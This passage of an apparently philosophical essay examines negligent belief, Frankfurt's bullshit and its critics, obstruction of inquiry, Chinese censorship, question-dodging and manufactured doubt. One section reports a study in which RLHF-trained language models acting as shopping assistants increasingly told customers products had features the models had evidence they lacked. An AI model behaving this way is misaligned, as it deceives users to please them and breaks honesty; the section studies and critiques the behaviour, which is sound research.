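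The first part of the test may also protect people who deceive themselves. By the time the ship sailed, Clifford's owner no longer believed it was likely to sink. The more completely he had persuaded himself, the harder it would be to find that he was wilfully blind when it sailed. But a court might look back to the days when he still had doubts, and he could still be negligent even if he was not wilfully blind.

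### When failed inquiry deceives others

Not finding out affects others most directly when the person goes on to tell them something. If Clifford's shipowner says "she is perfectly sound", he believes it and is passing on his own mistake. But by asserting it plainly, he also implies that he is in a position to know. "The ship is sound, but I have no idea whether she is" sounds absurd, although both halves could be true. A hearer can ask "how do you know?", and a speaker who answers "I don't, I never looked" has more or less taken the assertion back.

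Many philosophers explain this with a norm of assertion. Timothy Williamson holds that people should assert only what they know, while others require only good reasons to believe it. On either view, a speaker who asserts something without qualification presents himself as having adequate grounds for it. The emigrants would therefore assume that the owner had good reason to trust the ship, perhaps a recent inspection, and they would be wrong about that even if the ship never sank.

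Whether the owner has deceived the emigrants depends on what he intended. If he really thinks Providence and past voyages are adequate grounds, he has misled them about his evidence without meaning to. Suppose the house seller sincerely believes her cellar is dry, knows she has never checked, and says "it never floods" so that the buyer won't bother with a survey. She isn't lying about the cellar, but she intends him to believe she has grounds she lacks. This is deception about the evidence, as in Carson's example of the man who solemnly asserts what he believes while hiding his reasons for doubt.

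A buyer can have a false belief about the seller's grounds without putting it into words, even if, as a critic might reply, buyers think about cellars and hardly ever about grounds. If he cancels his survey because she sounds as if she knows, and would rebook it on hearing that she never looked, he was relying on her having looked. A better objection is that the grounds people expect vary from case to case. People say "the shop's open till six" on little evidence and mislead nobody, because nobody expects them to have checked. So the argument works only where the hearer can reasonably expect better grounds than the speaker has, and a buyer who knows that the seller inherited the house last week cannot expect much.

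The argument also explains what is wrong when a seller who has silenced the plumber says "not that I know of". Her answer is true, and she has adequate grounds for it, since she is reporting her own ignorance. But the buyer will treat an owner's ignorance of floods as evidence that there were none, and hers is not, because she stopped the plumber from telling her. If she means him to rely on it anyway, she is paltering.

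Sincere people can do a lot of damage in this way. Clifford describes a society of agitators who publish grave charges against their fellow citizens. They believe the charges, but a commission finds the accused innocent, on evidence that the agitators could easily have obtained. The agitators' readers had come to believe, falsely, that the accused were guilty and that somebody had looked into the charges. Clifford adds that the agitators would be no more honourable if a later investigation proved the charges true. The readers' belief in the guilt of the accused would then be true, but they would still be wrong to think that somebody had looked into the charges before publishing them.

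*Truthseeking is the ground in which other principles grow* goes further and claims that most distortion comes from people who bias their own view of the facts and pass it on, rather than from deliberate lying. The essay offers no data to support this, but it gives a plausible example. A doctor who is sure that his cancer drug works would never falsify results, but in his own mind he plays down the side effects and exaggerates the improvements. A liar who kept track of the real figures might eventually find the harm too much even for him. The doctor has no accurate figures to check, and his assistants may be skewing the results before he sees them.

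The essay also criticizes writers who cite works that they will neither defend nor abandon. When a reader shows that one of these works is badly flawed, the writer keeps the conclusion and cites another source that is just as weak. A citation implies that a claim rests on the cited work, so readers who don't check it misjudge the basis for the claim, while those who do spend hours refuting evidence the writer never relied on.

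## Indifference to whether a statement is true

A careless inquirer usually ends up with a belief and passes it on sincerely, but other people talk without caring whether what they say is true. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called such talk bullshit in a 1986 essay, which later became the bestselling book *On Bullshit* (Frankfurt, 2005). He describes a Fourth of July orator who holds forth about the Founding Fathers and divine guidance. The orator wants the crowd to think he is a patriot, and he chooses his sentences for that purpose. He isn't trying to convince anyone of anything about American history.

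A house seller who says whatever will sell the house is indifferent to whether her statements are true. When a buyer asks about the cellar, she says it is "bone dry, never had a drop". She has never looked, and she would have given the same answer if she had.

On Frankfurt's account, a liar hides that she wants her listener to believe something false, while a bullshitter hides that she does not care whether what she says is true. Friends who try out wild opinions on each other are not bullshitting in this sense, because none of them pretends to mean what they say.

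### Frankfurt's argument

Frankfurt's best-known claim is that bullshit is "a greater enemy of the truth than lies are". He argues for it roughly as follows:

1. A liar has to attend to the truth. She cannot invent a lie without thinking she knows what is true, and to make it convincing she has to fit it in among the surrounding facts.
2. A bullshitter attends only to the effect of his words. The facts do not constrain him, and he will fake the surroundings too if he needs to.
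3. People who talk like this too often may lose the habit of noticing how things are. Lying does less damage of this kind, because liars have to keep track of the facts in order to avoid them.
4. So bullshit is the greater enemy of the truth.

### Does a liar have to attend to the truth?

On the traditional definition, a liar must have a view about whether her statement is true, even if that view is mistaken, as it was for Sartre's prisoner. But if Carson is right that a liar need only not believe what she says, someone with no view can lie, and Frankfurt's contrast between liars and bullshitters disappears.

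Frankfurt adds that a liar responds to the truth and, to that extent, respects it. This seems too generous. A burglar who studies a house's floor plan does not thereby respect the house. Frankfurt's argument requires only that the liar know what is true.

A more serious difficulty is that people can know that a statement is false and still not care. Frankfurt later accepted this about advertisers, who he thought decide what to say without caring what is true. If they also know what is wrong with the product, they are lying as well. In *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars*, Stokke and Fallis (2025) similarly describe an orator who has researched George Washington's life and firmly believes that the story of the cherry tree is false, but tells it anyway to look patriotic. She is lying, although she doesn't care whether the crowd believes the story.

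Some classifications still treat lies and bullshit as separate categories, as Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do in *AVCORP* when they sort players' remarks in a deception game. But if one remark can be both, we cannot simply rank lies against bullshit. It is more useful to compare speakers by whether what they say depends on what they believe.

### Does a bullshitter attend only to the effect?

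Frankfurt says that bullshit is unavoidable whenever circumstances require someone to talk without knowing what he is talking about. Many people in this position care about the truth. Suppose a junior minister goes on the radio to discuss rail fares, and the presenter asks her why a dam burst an hour ago. She can say that she doesn't know, so "unavoidable" is too strong. If she instead gives a confident explanation and hopes it is correct, she is passing off a guess as knowledge. She would much rather be right, but that preference did not determine what she said.

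Frankfurt's wording allows for her, since he says only that truth is of no "central interest" to the bullshitter. He also accepts that bullshitters look at the facts when these affect whether they will get away with something, and that people in advertising and politics take enormous care over every word. So he probably means that whether a statement is true does not settle whether the bullshitter makes it.

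*What's Wrong with Bullshit* (2024) objects to Frankfurt's account that some typical bullshit does track the truth, such as graphs that are literally accurate but present the data deceptively. People do call such graphs bullshit, but whoever draws one has to know the figures well and is paltering. Frankfurt could exclude these cases, but he would then have to admit that his account doesn't capture everything people mean by the word.

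Harry Frankfurt's claim that a bullshitter always hides what he is doing does not fit some cases well. Kenyon and Saul find it hard to classify the falsehoods of Donald Trump and Boris Johnson with philosophers' standard categories, because the two men often seem uninterested even in making them plausible. A speaker who makes so little effort to be plausible is not hiding much, although many people believe him.

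### The bullshitter who happens to be right

Bullshit need not be false. Frankfurt compares it to a counterfeit, which can be a perfect copy but is still a fake because of how it was made. Suppose a seller tells a buyer that her cellar is dry without caring whether it is, and it turns out to be dry. The buyer has acquired a true belief and paid a fair price, but he can still complain that he thought she was reporting on the cellar when she wasn't. Her statement was worthless as evidence, because she would have said the same if the cellar were flooded.

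Four imaginary estate agents can illustrate how indifference to the truth compares with lying. Each sells many houses, a third of which have wet cellars. One agent lies for the pleasure of it, and Augustine considered only such people real liars. Frankfurt thinks they are very rare.

| Agent | What she says of a dry cellar | What she says of a wet cellar | What a buyer who knows her habits learns from "it's dry" |
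|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, and has looked | "Dry" | "Wet" | The cellar is dry |
| Lies for pleasure, and has looked | "Wet" | "Dry" | The cellar is wet |
| Lies for profit, and has looked | "Dry" | "Dry" | Nothing |
| Bullshits, and has never looked | "Dry" | "Dry" | Nothing |

The agent who lies for profit and the one who bullshits are equally useless to buyers who know their habits. They are also equally harmful to buyers who trust them, since each leaves a third of her buyers with a wet cellar that they believe is dry. For buyers, then, bullshit is no worse than the most common sort of lie. But the agent who lies for profit knows which cellars flood and might tell a court or have a change of heart, while the bullshitter doesn't know. Frankfurt's conclusion that bullshit is worse therefore seems to rest on his claim that habitual bullshitting weakens the speaker's own grip on the facts,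 for which he offers no evidence.

### Experiments on bullshitting

Psychologists have mostly studied when people bullshit and who does it most. In *Antecedents of Bullshitting*, John Petrocelli (2018) asked 594 online participants to explain why a man called Jim had pulled out of a city council election. He varied whether they knew anything about Jim's personality, whether their audience knew Jim, and whether they had to give an opinion. Participants then rated how much they had cared about evidence and truth when answering. They admitted to more bullshitting when they felt obliged to answer and when they could expect to get away with it.

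In a second experiment, 234 students gave their views on topics such as capital punishment. Some expected to justify these views to someone else. These students reported more bullshitting if that person shared their views than if the person disagreed or they did not know what the person thought.

The result about Jim is hard to interpret, because participants who knew nothing about him had no evidence to explain his behaviour and may have been admitting this. Like the junior minister, they might have cared about the truth but lacked the means to find it. The experiment with students is better evidence of indifference, because Petrocelli changed only the audience, not what the students knew.

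Shane Littrell, Evan Risko and Jonathan Fugelsang (2021) developed the Bullshitting Frequency Scale, which asks people how often they bullshit in everyday situations. It separates persuasive bullshitting, which aims to impress or persuade, from evasive bullshitting, which avoids a direct answer that might hurt someone or cause trouble. In four studies, people who said they bullshitted often tended to score lower on honesty, cognitive ability and open-mindedness. The researchers also found that the scale measures something distinct from lying. Because the scale relies on self-reports, its results could be inaccurate if frequent bullshitters answer carelessly.

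Philosophers disagree about whether evasion belongs on such a scale. Briciu notes that Carson counts some evasive answers as bullshit while others have different intuitions, and that appealing to cases may never settle such disputes. Someone who dodges a question often knows the answer and avoids revealing it, as the pirates did in the treasure game when they chose hints that fitted every map. That takes attention to the truth, so the two halves of the scale may measure different things.

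In a follow-up with 826 participants, the same researchers found that people who often engaged in persuasive bullshitting were more susceptible to several kinds of misleading information. The link held after the researchers allowed for cognitive ability and thinking style. This fits Frankfurt's claim that the habit dulls a person's sense of how things are. But the studies did not follow anyone over time, and the cause could run the other way. People who cannot tell sense from nonsense may bullshit more because they don't notice they are doing it.

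How often people bullshit is also different from how well they do it. Martin Turpin and colleagues (2021) asked participants to explain concepts, some of which did not exist, and had others rate the explanations. Those who produced the most convincing bullshit scored higher on measures of intelligence, and observers judged them more intelligent. So there is little reason to think all bullshitters are confused.

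Frankfurt also observed that people tolerate bullshit more readily than lies, and left readers to explain why. Petrocelli, Seta and Seta (2023) tested whether this tolerance is harmful. Their participants read an advertisement and learned that its source was either a liar or a bullshitter. They discounted the message less if it came from a bullshitter, both immediately and after a delay. Some of this difference is reasonable, because a bullshitter's claim may well be true. But the result suggests that bullshit could do more damage than lies because people forget to ignore it.

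### Indifference to the inquiry under way

Stokke and Fallis originally explained bullshitting as indifference to inquiry, the shared project of finding out the truth by talking. They break this project down into questions under discussion, as Stokke does in his account of what speakers say. The orator who tells the cherry tree story is bullshitting because she doesn't want to settle any question about Washington. Louise, by contrast, wants to sell Tom an umbrella and falsely tells him that it is always raining in Chicago at this time of year. She wants to settle a question in the way that suits her, so on this account she is lying but not bullshitting. The same is true of most liars.

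The account also covers speakers who are careful to say only true things. For example, a press officer might fill five minutes with checked facts to use up the time, without caring whether they answer any questions.

Some people feel that Louise is bullshitting after all, so Stokke and Fallis explore a different test. Under this test, a speaker is not guided by the truth if she would say the same thing for the same reasons whether or not she believed it. Louise would talk about the rain to sell the umbrella even if she believed what she was saying, so she is bullshitting as well as lying. They contrast her with Jerry, who would rather watch television than go to Ben's for dinner and says that he is eating with his mother. Jerry is only lying, since if he really had been eating with his mother, he would have said so because it was true.

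Whether a speaker counts as indifferent to the truth depends largely on how we describe their reasons. Even if Jerry's engagement had been real, he might well have mentioned his mother to turn Ben down politely. Stokke and Fallis concede that they rely on the most plausible way of filling in his story.

They hope that the test will not count most ordinary lies as bullshit, but it may count more of them than they expect. A seller who knows that her cellar floods, and says that it never does, would probably have said the same about a dry cellar, because in both cases she wants to sell the house. Much lying for profit would then be bullshit too. This result is less tidy than that of the earlier account, but the new test identifies what matters to a buyer, which is whether the seller's answer depends on what she believes about the cellar.

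### Cohen's unclarifiable text

G. A. Cohen thought that Frankfurt had described only one kind of bullshit. In *Deeper into Bullshit*, Cohen points out that Frankfurt defines bullshit by the speaker's state of mind. Cohen was more interested in academic writing, and he defined it by the text itself. A student who cares about the truth may believe a worthless passage and repeat it, but what she says is still bullshit. Conversely, someone who cares nothing for the truth may happen to say something true and sensible, which isn't bullshit in Cohen's sense.

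He is particularly interested in a fault he calls "unclarifiable unclarity". A text has this fault if it is obscure and any clear version of it says something else. He also mentions grossly bad arguments, and speculation that nobody could check, such as the claim that people think about sex much more than they did a century ago.

Cohen borrows a test for unclarity from Arthur Brown, by which a sentence is unclear if adding or removing a "not" makes no difference to how plausible it seems. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues (2015) asked participants to rate the profundity of randomly generated sentences such as "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty". Anyone who accepts this sentence seems to have no reason to object to "Hidden meaning does not transform unparalleled abstract beauty". Because a computer put the original sentence together at random, Cohen's account can explain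 what is wrong with it, while a speaker's indifference to truth cannot.

However, the test as it stands wrongly flags some clear sentences. "The number of stars in the Milky Way is even" is exactly as plausible as its negation, because nobody has evidence either way. A better test would be whether the reader can say what the sentence rules out.

Good poetry may also be unclarifiable, so Cohen adds that bullshit lacks the suggestiveness that can make an obscure text worth reading. This keeps good poems from counting as bullshit, but critics will disagree about which obscure texts are suggestive.

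Cohen recommends that we criticise bullshit and not the people who produce it, partly because we can see the text but not the motive. This is good advice for reviewing philosophy, but it doesn't help the house buyer, because "never had a drop" is clear. Frankfurt and Cohen seem to be describing different faults that share a name. Cohen said that Frankfurt's kind of bullshit was only one of many, and Frankfurt replied that he didn't doubt it.

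### Cassam's epistemic insouciance

*Epistemic Insouciance* (Cassam, 2018) examines speakers' attitude towards their own beliefs, which lies behind what they say. Epistemic insouciance is a casual lack of concern about whether those beliefs have any basis in reality or adequate support from the best available evidence. Cassam regards bullshit in Frankfurt's sense as its main product. In a shorter article of the same title on the Blog of the APA (2018), he takes an example from a *Washington Post* report about President Trump. Trump had reportedly boasted of telling the Canadian prime minister, Justin Trudeau, that America had a trade deficit with Canada, despite having no idea whether this was true.

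Insouciance differs from wilful ignorance. Clifford's shipowner avoided an inspection because he feared what it would cost him. An insouciant owner would not bother with one even if it were free and certain to bring good news. A person can also bullshit without being insouciant. A copywriter might read the medical journals carefully before choosing his own headache tablets, then write whatever sells his client's brand. He is careless of the truth only in his professional writing. So insouciance may explain a lot of bullshit, but it cannot be part of the definition.

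Cassam considers insouciance both a vice and a posture, meaning an attitude towards things like evidence and inquiry. He defines epistemic vices as character traits, attitudes or ways of thinking that systematically obstruct knowledge. A single boast about one meeting can illustrate the posture, but only a pattern of behaviour would show the vice.

### Measuring indifference in language models

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tried to measure indifference to truth in language models. They compared what a model told a user with its belief, which they took to be the probability it gave to the statement in a multiple-choice question. Their index is 1 − |*r*|, where *r* is the correlation between belief and claim, so it is 0 when the two are perfectly correlated and 1 when they are uncorrelated. They tested small Llama models as shopping assistants before and after reinforcement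 learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. The training raised the index by 0.285. When Llama-3-8b had information that a product lacked the feature a customer wanted, it claimed the product had the feature 11.8% of the time before training and 67.9% afterwards. When it had no information either way, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. Liang and colleagues conclude that the training mainly made the models less committed to reporting the truth, rather than more confused about it. The models were trained for customers' immediate satisfaction, so the results may not apply to models trained on human approval in other ways.

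A high index does not distinguish bullshit from lying for profit. Suppose an estate agent knows that five of her ten cellars flood, but admits to only one and calls the other nine dry. She has told four lies, yet her index is 0.67. Only someone who consistently says the opposite of what she believes, like Augustine's rare liar for pleasure, gets the low score that Liang and colleagues associate with lying. Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu object more fundamentally that these systems have no beliefs in any meaningful sense, so any bullshit must come from their designers' intentions. Liang and colleagues reply that we can treat what a model prioritises as its effective intent, and its internal representation of reality as its effective belief. This may be enough for what Michael Hicks and colleagues (2024) call soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to the truth. But Frankfurt's bullshitter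 also hides what he is up to, and a weak correlation between probabilities and answers is not evidence that a model is hiding anything.

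## Obstructing other people's inquiry

Obstruction makes it harder, more expensive or riskier for other people to find something out. For example, a seller who knows the cellar floods can say nothing about it and hide the key on the morning of the buyer's survey. If the surveyor reports "no access to cellar", the buyer has no false belief about the cellar and knows that it wasn't checked. Chisholm and Feehan would call this negative deception.

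People can obstruct an inquiry even into something they know nothing about. A seller who has never been in the cellar may hide the key because she fears what the surveyor would find. Obstruction can also hide more than concealing a single fact would. If a seller stacks boxes in front of a tide mark on the cellar wall, the surveyor may still notice dry rot in the beams, but if he can't get in, he will find neither.

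### Peirce's rule

The best-known rule against obstruction comes from a lecture by the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, given on 21 February 1898 according to *Emptiness and desire in the first rule of logic* (Pelkey, 2018). Peirce's first rule of reason was that to learn, you must desire to learn and not be satisfied with what you are already inclined to think. From this he drew the corollary "Do not block the way of inquiry," which he wanted to see on every wall of the city of philosophy.

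Pelkey complains that scholars often mistake the corollary for the rule. He also argues that dissatisfaction comes before desire in Peirce's rule, because people start to inquire when they sense that they lack something. If so, someone can block an inquiry without hiding anything, by persuading people that they lack nothing or that looking would be pointless.

All four of Peirce's examples of blocking inquiry work this way. Some people assert things with absolute certainty. Some maintain that something can never be known, as Auguste Comte did about the chemical composition of the stars. Some declare that an element of science is ultimate and has no explanation, and some that a law has reached its final and perfect form. Peirce thought people could try any theory, even a wrong one, provided that they held it in a way that let investigation continue.

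These are mostly sincere mistakes. Comte was not protecting a secret about the stars, and it isn't clear that he delayed anyone's research. Peirce says the ink was scarcely dry on Comte's page before the spectroscope was invented, but about 25 years passed before Kirchhoff and Bunsen used one to identify elements in the sun. Peirce was warning philosophers about doctrines that would discourage inquiry if people believed them, whereas a locked cellar stops the surveyor whatever he believes.

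### Five ways to obstruct

| Means | How it works | What the seller might do |
|---|---|---|
| Denying access | The evidence exists, but the inquirer cannot reach it | She hides the cellar key. |
| Destroying evidence | Nobody can ever examine it | She burns the insurer's letters about the floods. |
| Penalising those who ask | The inquirer could find out but fears the consequences | She threatens to sue a neighbour who talks to buyers. |
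| Raising the cost of asking | The inquirer could find out but decides that it is not worth the trouble | She hands over 900 unsorted pages of household papers. |
| Diverting the question | The inquirer loses track of what he wanted to know | Asked about water in the cellar, she gives a thorough account of its wiring. |

Some kinds of obstruction are much easier to notice than others. The surveyor knows he couldn't get in, and the neighbour knows she has been threatened. But a buyer who gives up on page 40 may think he lost interest, and one who hears about the wiring may believe he has his answer. Some obstructions also last longer than others. A second surveyor can come back with a locksmith, but he can't read documents that have been burned.

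### When evidence disappears

When someone destroys or withholds evidence, a court can presume that it would have counted against them. In *Armory v. Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop to have it valued. The goldsmith's apprentice removed the stones and gave him back the empty socket. The boy sued, but nobody could say what the missing stones were worth. The Chief Justice told the jury that unless the goldsmith produced the stones, they should award the value of the finest ones that would fit the socket.

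One reason for such a presumption is that destruction is itself evidence. Suppose sellers destroy letters that mention floods half the time, but destroy harmless letters only 5% of the time. A buyer who had put the chance of flooding at 20% should then raise it to 71% on learning that the letters were destroyed. This resembles the argument that buyers should assume the worst when a seller is silent, except that here the seller has done something that honest sellers rarely do.

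The other reasons do not depend on what the letters probably contained. Someone has to bear the risk that the court will get the facts wrong, and it seems fair for the person who made them impossible to establish to bear it. The presumption also deters people from destroying evidence, because if juries ignored missing letters, anyone with damaging ones would gain by burning them.

These reasons conflict when someone loses evidence by accident. If careless people lose harmless and damaging letters equally often, jurors can infer nothing about the letters' contents from the loss, but the other side is as badly off as if they had been destroyed on purpose. American federal courts used to disagree about such cases. Since 2015, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure has required a judge to find that a party intended to deprive its opponent of lost electronic information before telling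 jurors that they may or must presume it was unfavourable to that party. For careless losses that harm the opponent, the judge may order milder remedies. Even when jurors presume the evidence was unfavourable, they must guess how bad it was, so someone who burned letters worse than a jury would imagine may still be better off.

### Fear, friction and flooding

Governments can use penalties and obstacles on a much larger scale. In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, political scientist Roberts (2017) divides Chinese censorship into fear, friction and flooding. Fear means threatening to punish people for what they say. The laws are vague enough to apply to almost anyone, but Roberts says the government mainly uses them against journalists, activists, academics and people with large online followings.

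Friction makes information take more time or money to get. The Great Firewall blocks many foreign websites, but people willing to spend both can get round it with a virtual private network (VPN). Social media companies also delete posts and filter keywords, so readers have to search harder for news of a censored event. Flooding means producing so much distracting material that readers struggle to find anything else. Roberts, Gary King and Jennifer Pan estimated that government workers write about 448 million social media posts a year for this purpose, most of them cheerleading for the government and many timed to coincide with crises.

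Few people in China evade the Firewall. According to Roberts, only about 3–5% of urban residents said in surveys that they used a VPN. China had roughly 100 times as many internet users as Hong Kong, where Twitter was not blocked, but only about the same number of regular Twitter users. When researchers asked people who knew they could evade the Firewall why they didn't, many said they had no reason to, didn't know how, or found it too bothersome, and very few said they were afraid.

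These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Chinese users had attractive domestic websites, so many might have ignored Twitter even if it had been freely available, and people who are afraid of their government may not say so in a survey. Yuyu Chen and David Yang (2019) found further reason for doubt when they gave students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet. Access alone did not lead the students to seek out politically sensitive information, but those who were also temporarily encouraged to read foreign news kept reading it after the encouragement ended. So the price of a VPN was not the only obstacle, and perhaps not the main one. Peirce's first rule would lead us to expect this, because people who have never read a newspaper don't know what they are missing.

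The block on Instagram during the 2014 protests in Hong Kong is better evidence, because it made the service harder to reach for people who already wanted it. Instagram use in mainland China fell overall, so the block worked on many of them. But Roberts and William Hobbs believe that it also prompted millions of VPN downloads, and that people then used the VPNs to reach Twitter, Facebook and Wikipedia as well. In *How sudden censorship can increase access to information*, they found that previously apathetic users began to discuss the protests and engage with activists. They call this a gateway effect. Someone who gets a VPN to look at photographs can also read the news with it, even if they weren't angry about censorship or interested in politics.

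Friction therefore seems to work best when people do not notice it. In one survey, only half of urban internet users in China knew that the Great Firewall existed, and Roberts suggests that many people who encounter censorship blame a computer fault. Those who do recognise it tend to be angry rather than afraid. UCI Law's *Fear or Friction?*, a summary of a talk by Roberts, reports that awareness of censorship did not stop blog posts from spreading and often led people to look for more information, while small obstacles that the public did not notice were effective. Roberts told Farrell in *China is weaponizing online distraction* that friction and flooding reroute internet users without making the censorship obvious.

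Small obstacles to sharing can greatly reduce how many people a story reaches. Suppose 1,000 people read a story and each reader passes it on to 1.2 new readers on average. The twentieth round of sharing will reach about 38,000 new people. If a censor's deletions and filters cut sharing by a quarter, anyone determined to read the story can still find it, but each reader passes it on to only 0.9 others on average, and the twentieth round reaches about 120.

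Roberts found that people who evade the Firewall are generally younger, richer, better educated and more interested in politics than those who don't, so she compares the Firewall to a regressive tax. A government can let a small elite read freely if what its members learn doesn't spread.

### Answering a different question

An individual speaker can divert a question by answering a different one. In *The Artful Dodger*, Todd Rogers and Michael Norton tested how well this works by showing 333 online participants a mock political debate. One speaker always gave the same answer about universal health care, but the moderator asked him about health care in some versions and illegal drug use in others. Afterwards, participants picked the question he had been asked from a list of four. When the question had been about health care, 85% chose correctly, compared with 45% when it had been about drug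 use. Most of those who got it wrong after a dodge thought the moderator had asked about health care.

Rogers and Norton argue that listeners normally concentrate on whether they like a speaker, which leaves less attention for whether he is answering the question. Among participants who saw a speaker dodge a question, 69% remembered what had been asked if they were told to watch for whether he answered it. This fell to 39% with no instructions and to 25%, the rate expected from guessing, when participants had to judge how much they liked the speakers.

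Two further experiments also measured what listeners thought of the speaker, averaging ratings of his honesty, trustworthiness, likeability and ability.

| Experiment | What the speaker did | Listeners who recalled the question | Average rating (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Answered the question | 82% | 3.46 |
| Second | Answered a similar question | 54% | 3.28 |
| Second | Answered a very different question | 70% | 2.75 |
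| Third | Answered the question fluently | 84% | 3.31 |
| Third | Answered the question, stumbling | 84% | 2.78 |
| Third | Answered a similar question fluently | 67% | 3.24 |

Listeners approved of the speaker less when he answered a question about the War on Terror by talking about health care. When he dodged a question more similar to the one he answered, his approval did not measurably drop, and listeners preferred that dodge to an honest answer full of "um"s.

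Rogers and Norton link this tolerance to listeners' failure to notice the dodge, but their results don't fully support this explanation. After the similar dodge, listeners who remembered the real question rated the speaker about the same as those who had forgotten it. Those who remembered may have noticed the dodge and not minded, or they may have thought health care was a reasonable way to approach the drug problem. The size of the memory effect is also uncertain, because in conditions without special instructions, 39% of participants recalled the question after this dodge in the first experiment and 67% did in the third.

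The final experiment tested whether displaying the question on the screen during the answer would help viewers notice a dodge. Among participants who saw the dodge, 88% remembered what the moderator had asked when the question was displayed, compared with 39% when it wasn't. Television producers can do this easily, but it's harder in ordinary conversation. Rogers and Norton also warn that a vague caption such as "the economy" could help the dodger.

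Dodging a question can also lead to a criminal charge. During a grand jury investigation of steroids in sport, a prosecutor asked the baseball player Barry Bonds whether his trainer had ever given him anything to inject himself with. Bonds talked about his friendship with the trainer and about growing up with a famous father. In 2011 a trial jury convicted him of obstruction of justice, which Rogers and Norton attribute to how plainly unrelated his answer was. But a federal appeals court overturned the conviction in 2015 because there was too little evidence that the digression was material, meaning capable of influencing the grand jury. As in *Bronston*, a lawyer who notices that a witness hasn't answered the question can ask it again.

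### An argument about vegan diets

Ordinary arguments can also make a subject hard to discuss. In 2023 the blogger Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who had written several posts about nutritional problems among vegans, published an essay about vegan advocacy within effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. She claimed that advocates had used several techniques that made questions about vegan nutrition hard to raise.

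Some advocates suppressed inconvenient questions by objecting to the consequences of discussing a claim, such as more people eating meat, without showing that the claim was false. One had weighed the harm to badly nourished vegans against the harm to animals. Van Nostrand admired his frankness but replied that he could not know how many vegans were suffering unless people discussed the problem in public.

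Others answered claims that nobody had made. Van Nostrand would explicitly deny something in a post, and a commenter would attack her for asserting it, then often not reply when she pointed to the denial. Some critics' positions were too vague to answer. She asked one whether he thought that deficiencies didn't exist, didn't cause illness or hardly ever happened, and he thought none of these. After more than a dozen comments, they found that they disagreed mainly about how much the facts mattered.

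She complained most about citations that people abandoned when she checked them. One writer cited many studies in a post favouring vegan diets for cats, and she examined the one that looked strongest, a review. Only four of the studies in it had used blood tests, and more than half of the 39 animals in those four had eaten vegetarian rather than vegan food. The writer conceded that the review did not make a strong case and cited another paper. When she criticised that one too, he fell back on a theoretical argument from biochemistry, which she thought respectable and wished he had begun with.

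Each exchange might take only an hour or two, but Van Nostrand claims they together silenced the discussion. She recalls that after a year or two of such arguments on Facebook, members of the movement stopped saying anything publicly about diet that advocates would dislike, and complained to one another in private. Newcomers heard the moral case for veganism but not the practical difficulties, and some became ill. This is friction in Roberts's sense, though nobody planned it, and Van Nostrand thinks most of those responsible meant well.

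Her evidence is limited. She says she did not try to get a representative sample and drew heavily on comments on her own posts because they were the easiest to find. She also says she was drifting away from the movement while the Facebook discussions declined, so people may have stopped talking there for other reasons.

Several of the people Van Nostrand criticised disputed her summaries. The advocate who had weighed the harms said that he had never dismissed poorly planned vegan diets as an invented problem, and that he wanted public discussion to be framed differently, not silenced. Another critic listed six passages where he thought she had misdescribed what people wrote. A reader who later checked some of her sources agreed that she had mischaracterised people, though others thought her summaries were fair. Van Nostrand stood by her account of the advocate's views and linked to his objections,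 but she corrected a description of some survey data after a commenter showed it was wrong.

Her opponents' replies also took up her time, and she regarded some of them as more obstruction. But people who believe an essay has misrepresented them have to be able to say so. A reply isn't obstructive just because it takes time to answer, since every good objection does too. Van Nostrand recognises this by including counter-examples, such as a reader who asked about a point that confused him and accepted the answer. A useful sign is whether an answer advances the discussion. It is less clear when a series of bad replies justifies accusing someone of not seeking the truth.

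### When people may hinder an inquiry

It is right to resist some inquiries, such as those into private facts or dangerous methods. A hospital that won't let a journalist read a patient's file makes it harder to find something out, so on a purely causal definition it is obstructing. But it differs from the seller with the hidden key if it refuses openly and for a reason that does not depend on what the journalist would find.

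Openness matters because the buyer learns from an open refusal, as he would from a refusal to answer, that he is missing something. If he hears instead that the key is lost, he may wait for it to turn up. Other people can also challenge the reason for an open refusal. The second condition guards against people who cite a principle only when it suits them. If the hospital releases the files of patients who recovered and cites privacy for the rest, it is filtering the evidence.

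American court procedure meets both conditions when it lets lawyers withhold confidential communications with their clients, whereas a client who shreds those communications meets neither. The lawyers must say that they are withholding documents and describe them well enough for the other side to contest the claim. The privilege covers helpful letters as well as damaging ones.

Dangerous research is a harder case, because the reason for refusing does seem to depend on what people might find. A chemist may decline to test whether a common solvent can be turned into a poison because the answer might be yes. But she doesn't know the answer, and she would refuse whichever way it turned out. She wants to prevent the harm people could do with a true answer, whereas a company that cancels a safety trial for fear of the results wants people to go on believing a particular answer.

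People can also refuse openly but give a suspect reason. In 2014, after an animal rights group released footage of workers abusing cows at a dairy, Idaho made it a crime to film a farm's operations without the owner's consent. Supporters said the law protected privacy and property. A federal appeals court struck down the ban on filming in 2018, pointing out that it would have allowed someone to record a farmer's antique cars but not the mistreatment of his animals. Concern for privacy doesn't explain that difference, because it would have applied to both recordings.

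## Manufactured uncertainty: making a settled question look open

A seller who can't keep the surveyor out of her cellar can still commission groundwater reports that make his findings look disputed. The reports only need to make the buyer think that nobody knows whether the cellar is dry.

Doubt is useful to the seller because it often leads to much the same decision as a favourable answer. Suppose regular flooding lowers the value of the house by £30,000. A buyer who is sure the cellar floods will take £30,000 off his offer. If the reports leave him thinking that flooding is as likely as not, he should take off about £15,000. If he ignores faults that nobody has proved, he will take off nothing. Similarly, a smoker who suspends judgment about whether smoking causes cancer will probably go on smoking, and a government that thinks a question is still open may wait for more research.

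Manufactured uncertainty is doubt that someone creates to serve an interest and that goes beyond what the evidence warrants. A drug company that criticises a rival's trial serves its own interest, but the doubt it raises may be warranted. A muddled lecturer may leave students with far too much doubt, but does not do so to serve anyone's interest.

### Is it deception to leave someone in doubt?

Someone who suspends judgment about whether smoking causes cancer may have a false belief about the evidence, like the buyer with the groundwater reports, even though he has none about smoking. If a company persuades him that experts are divided when they are not, it clearly deceives him.

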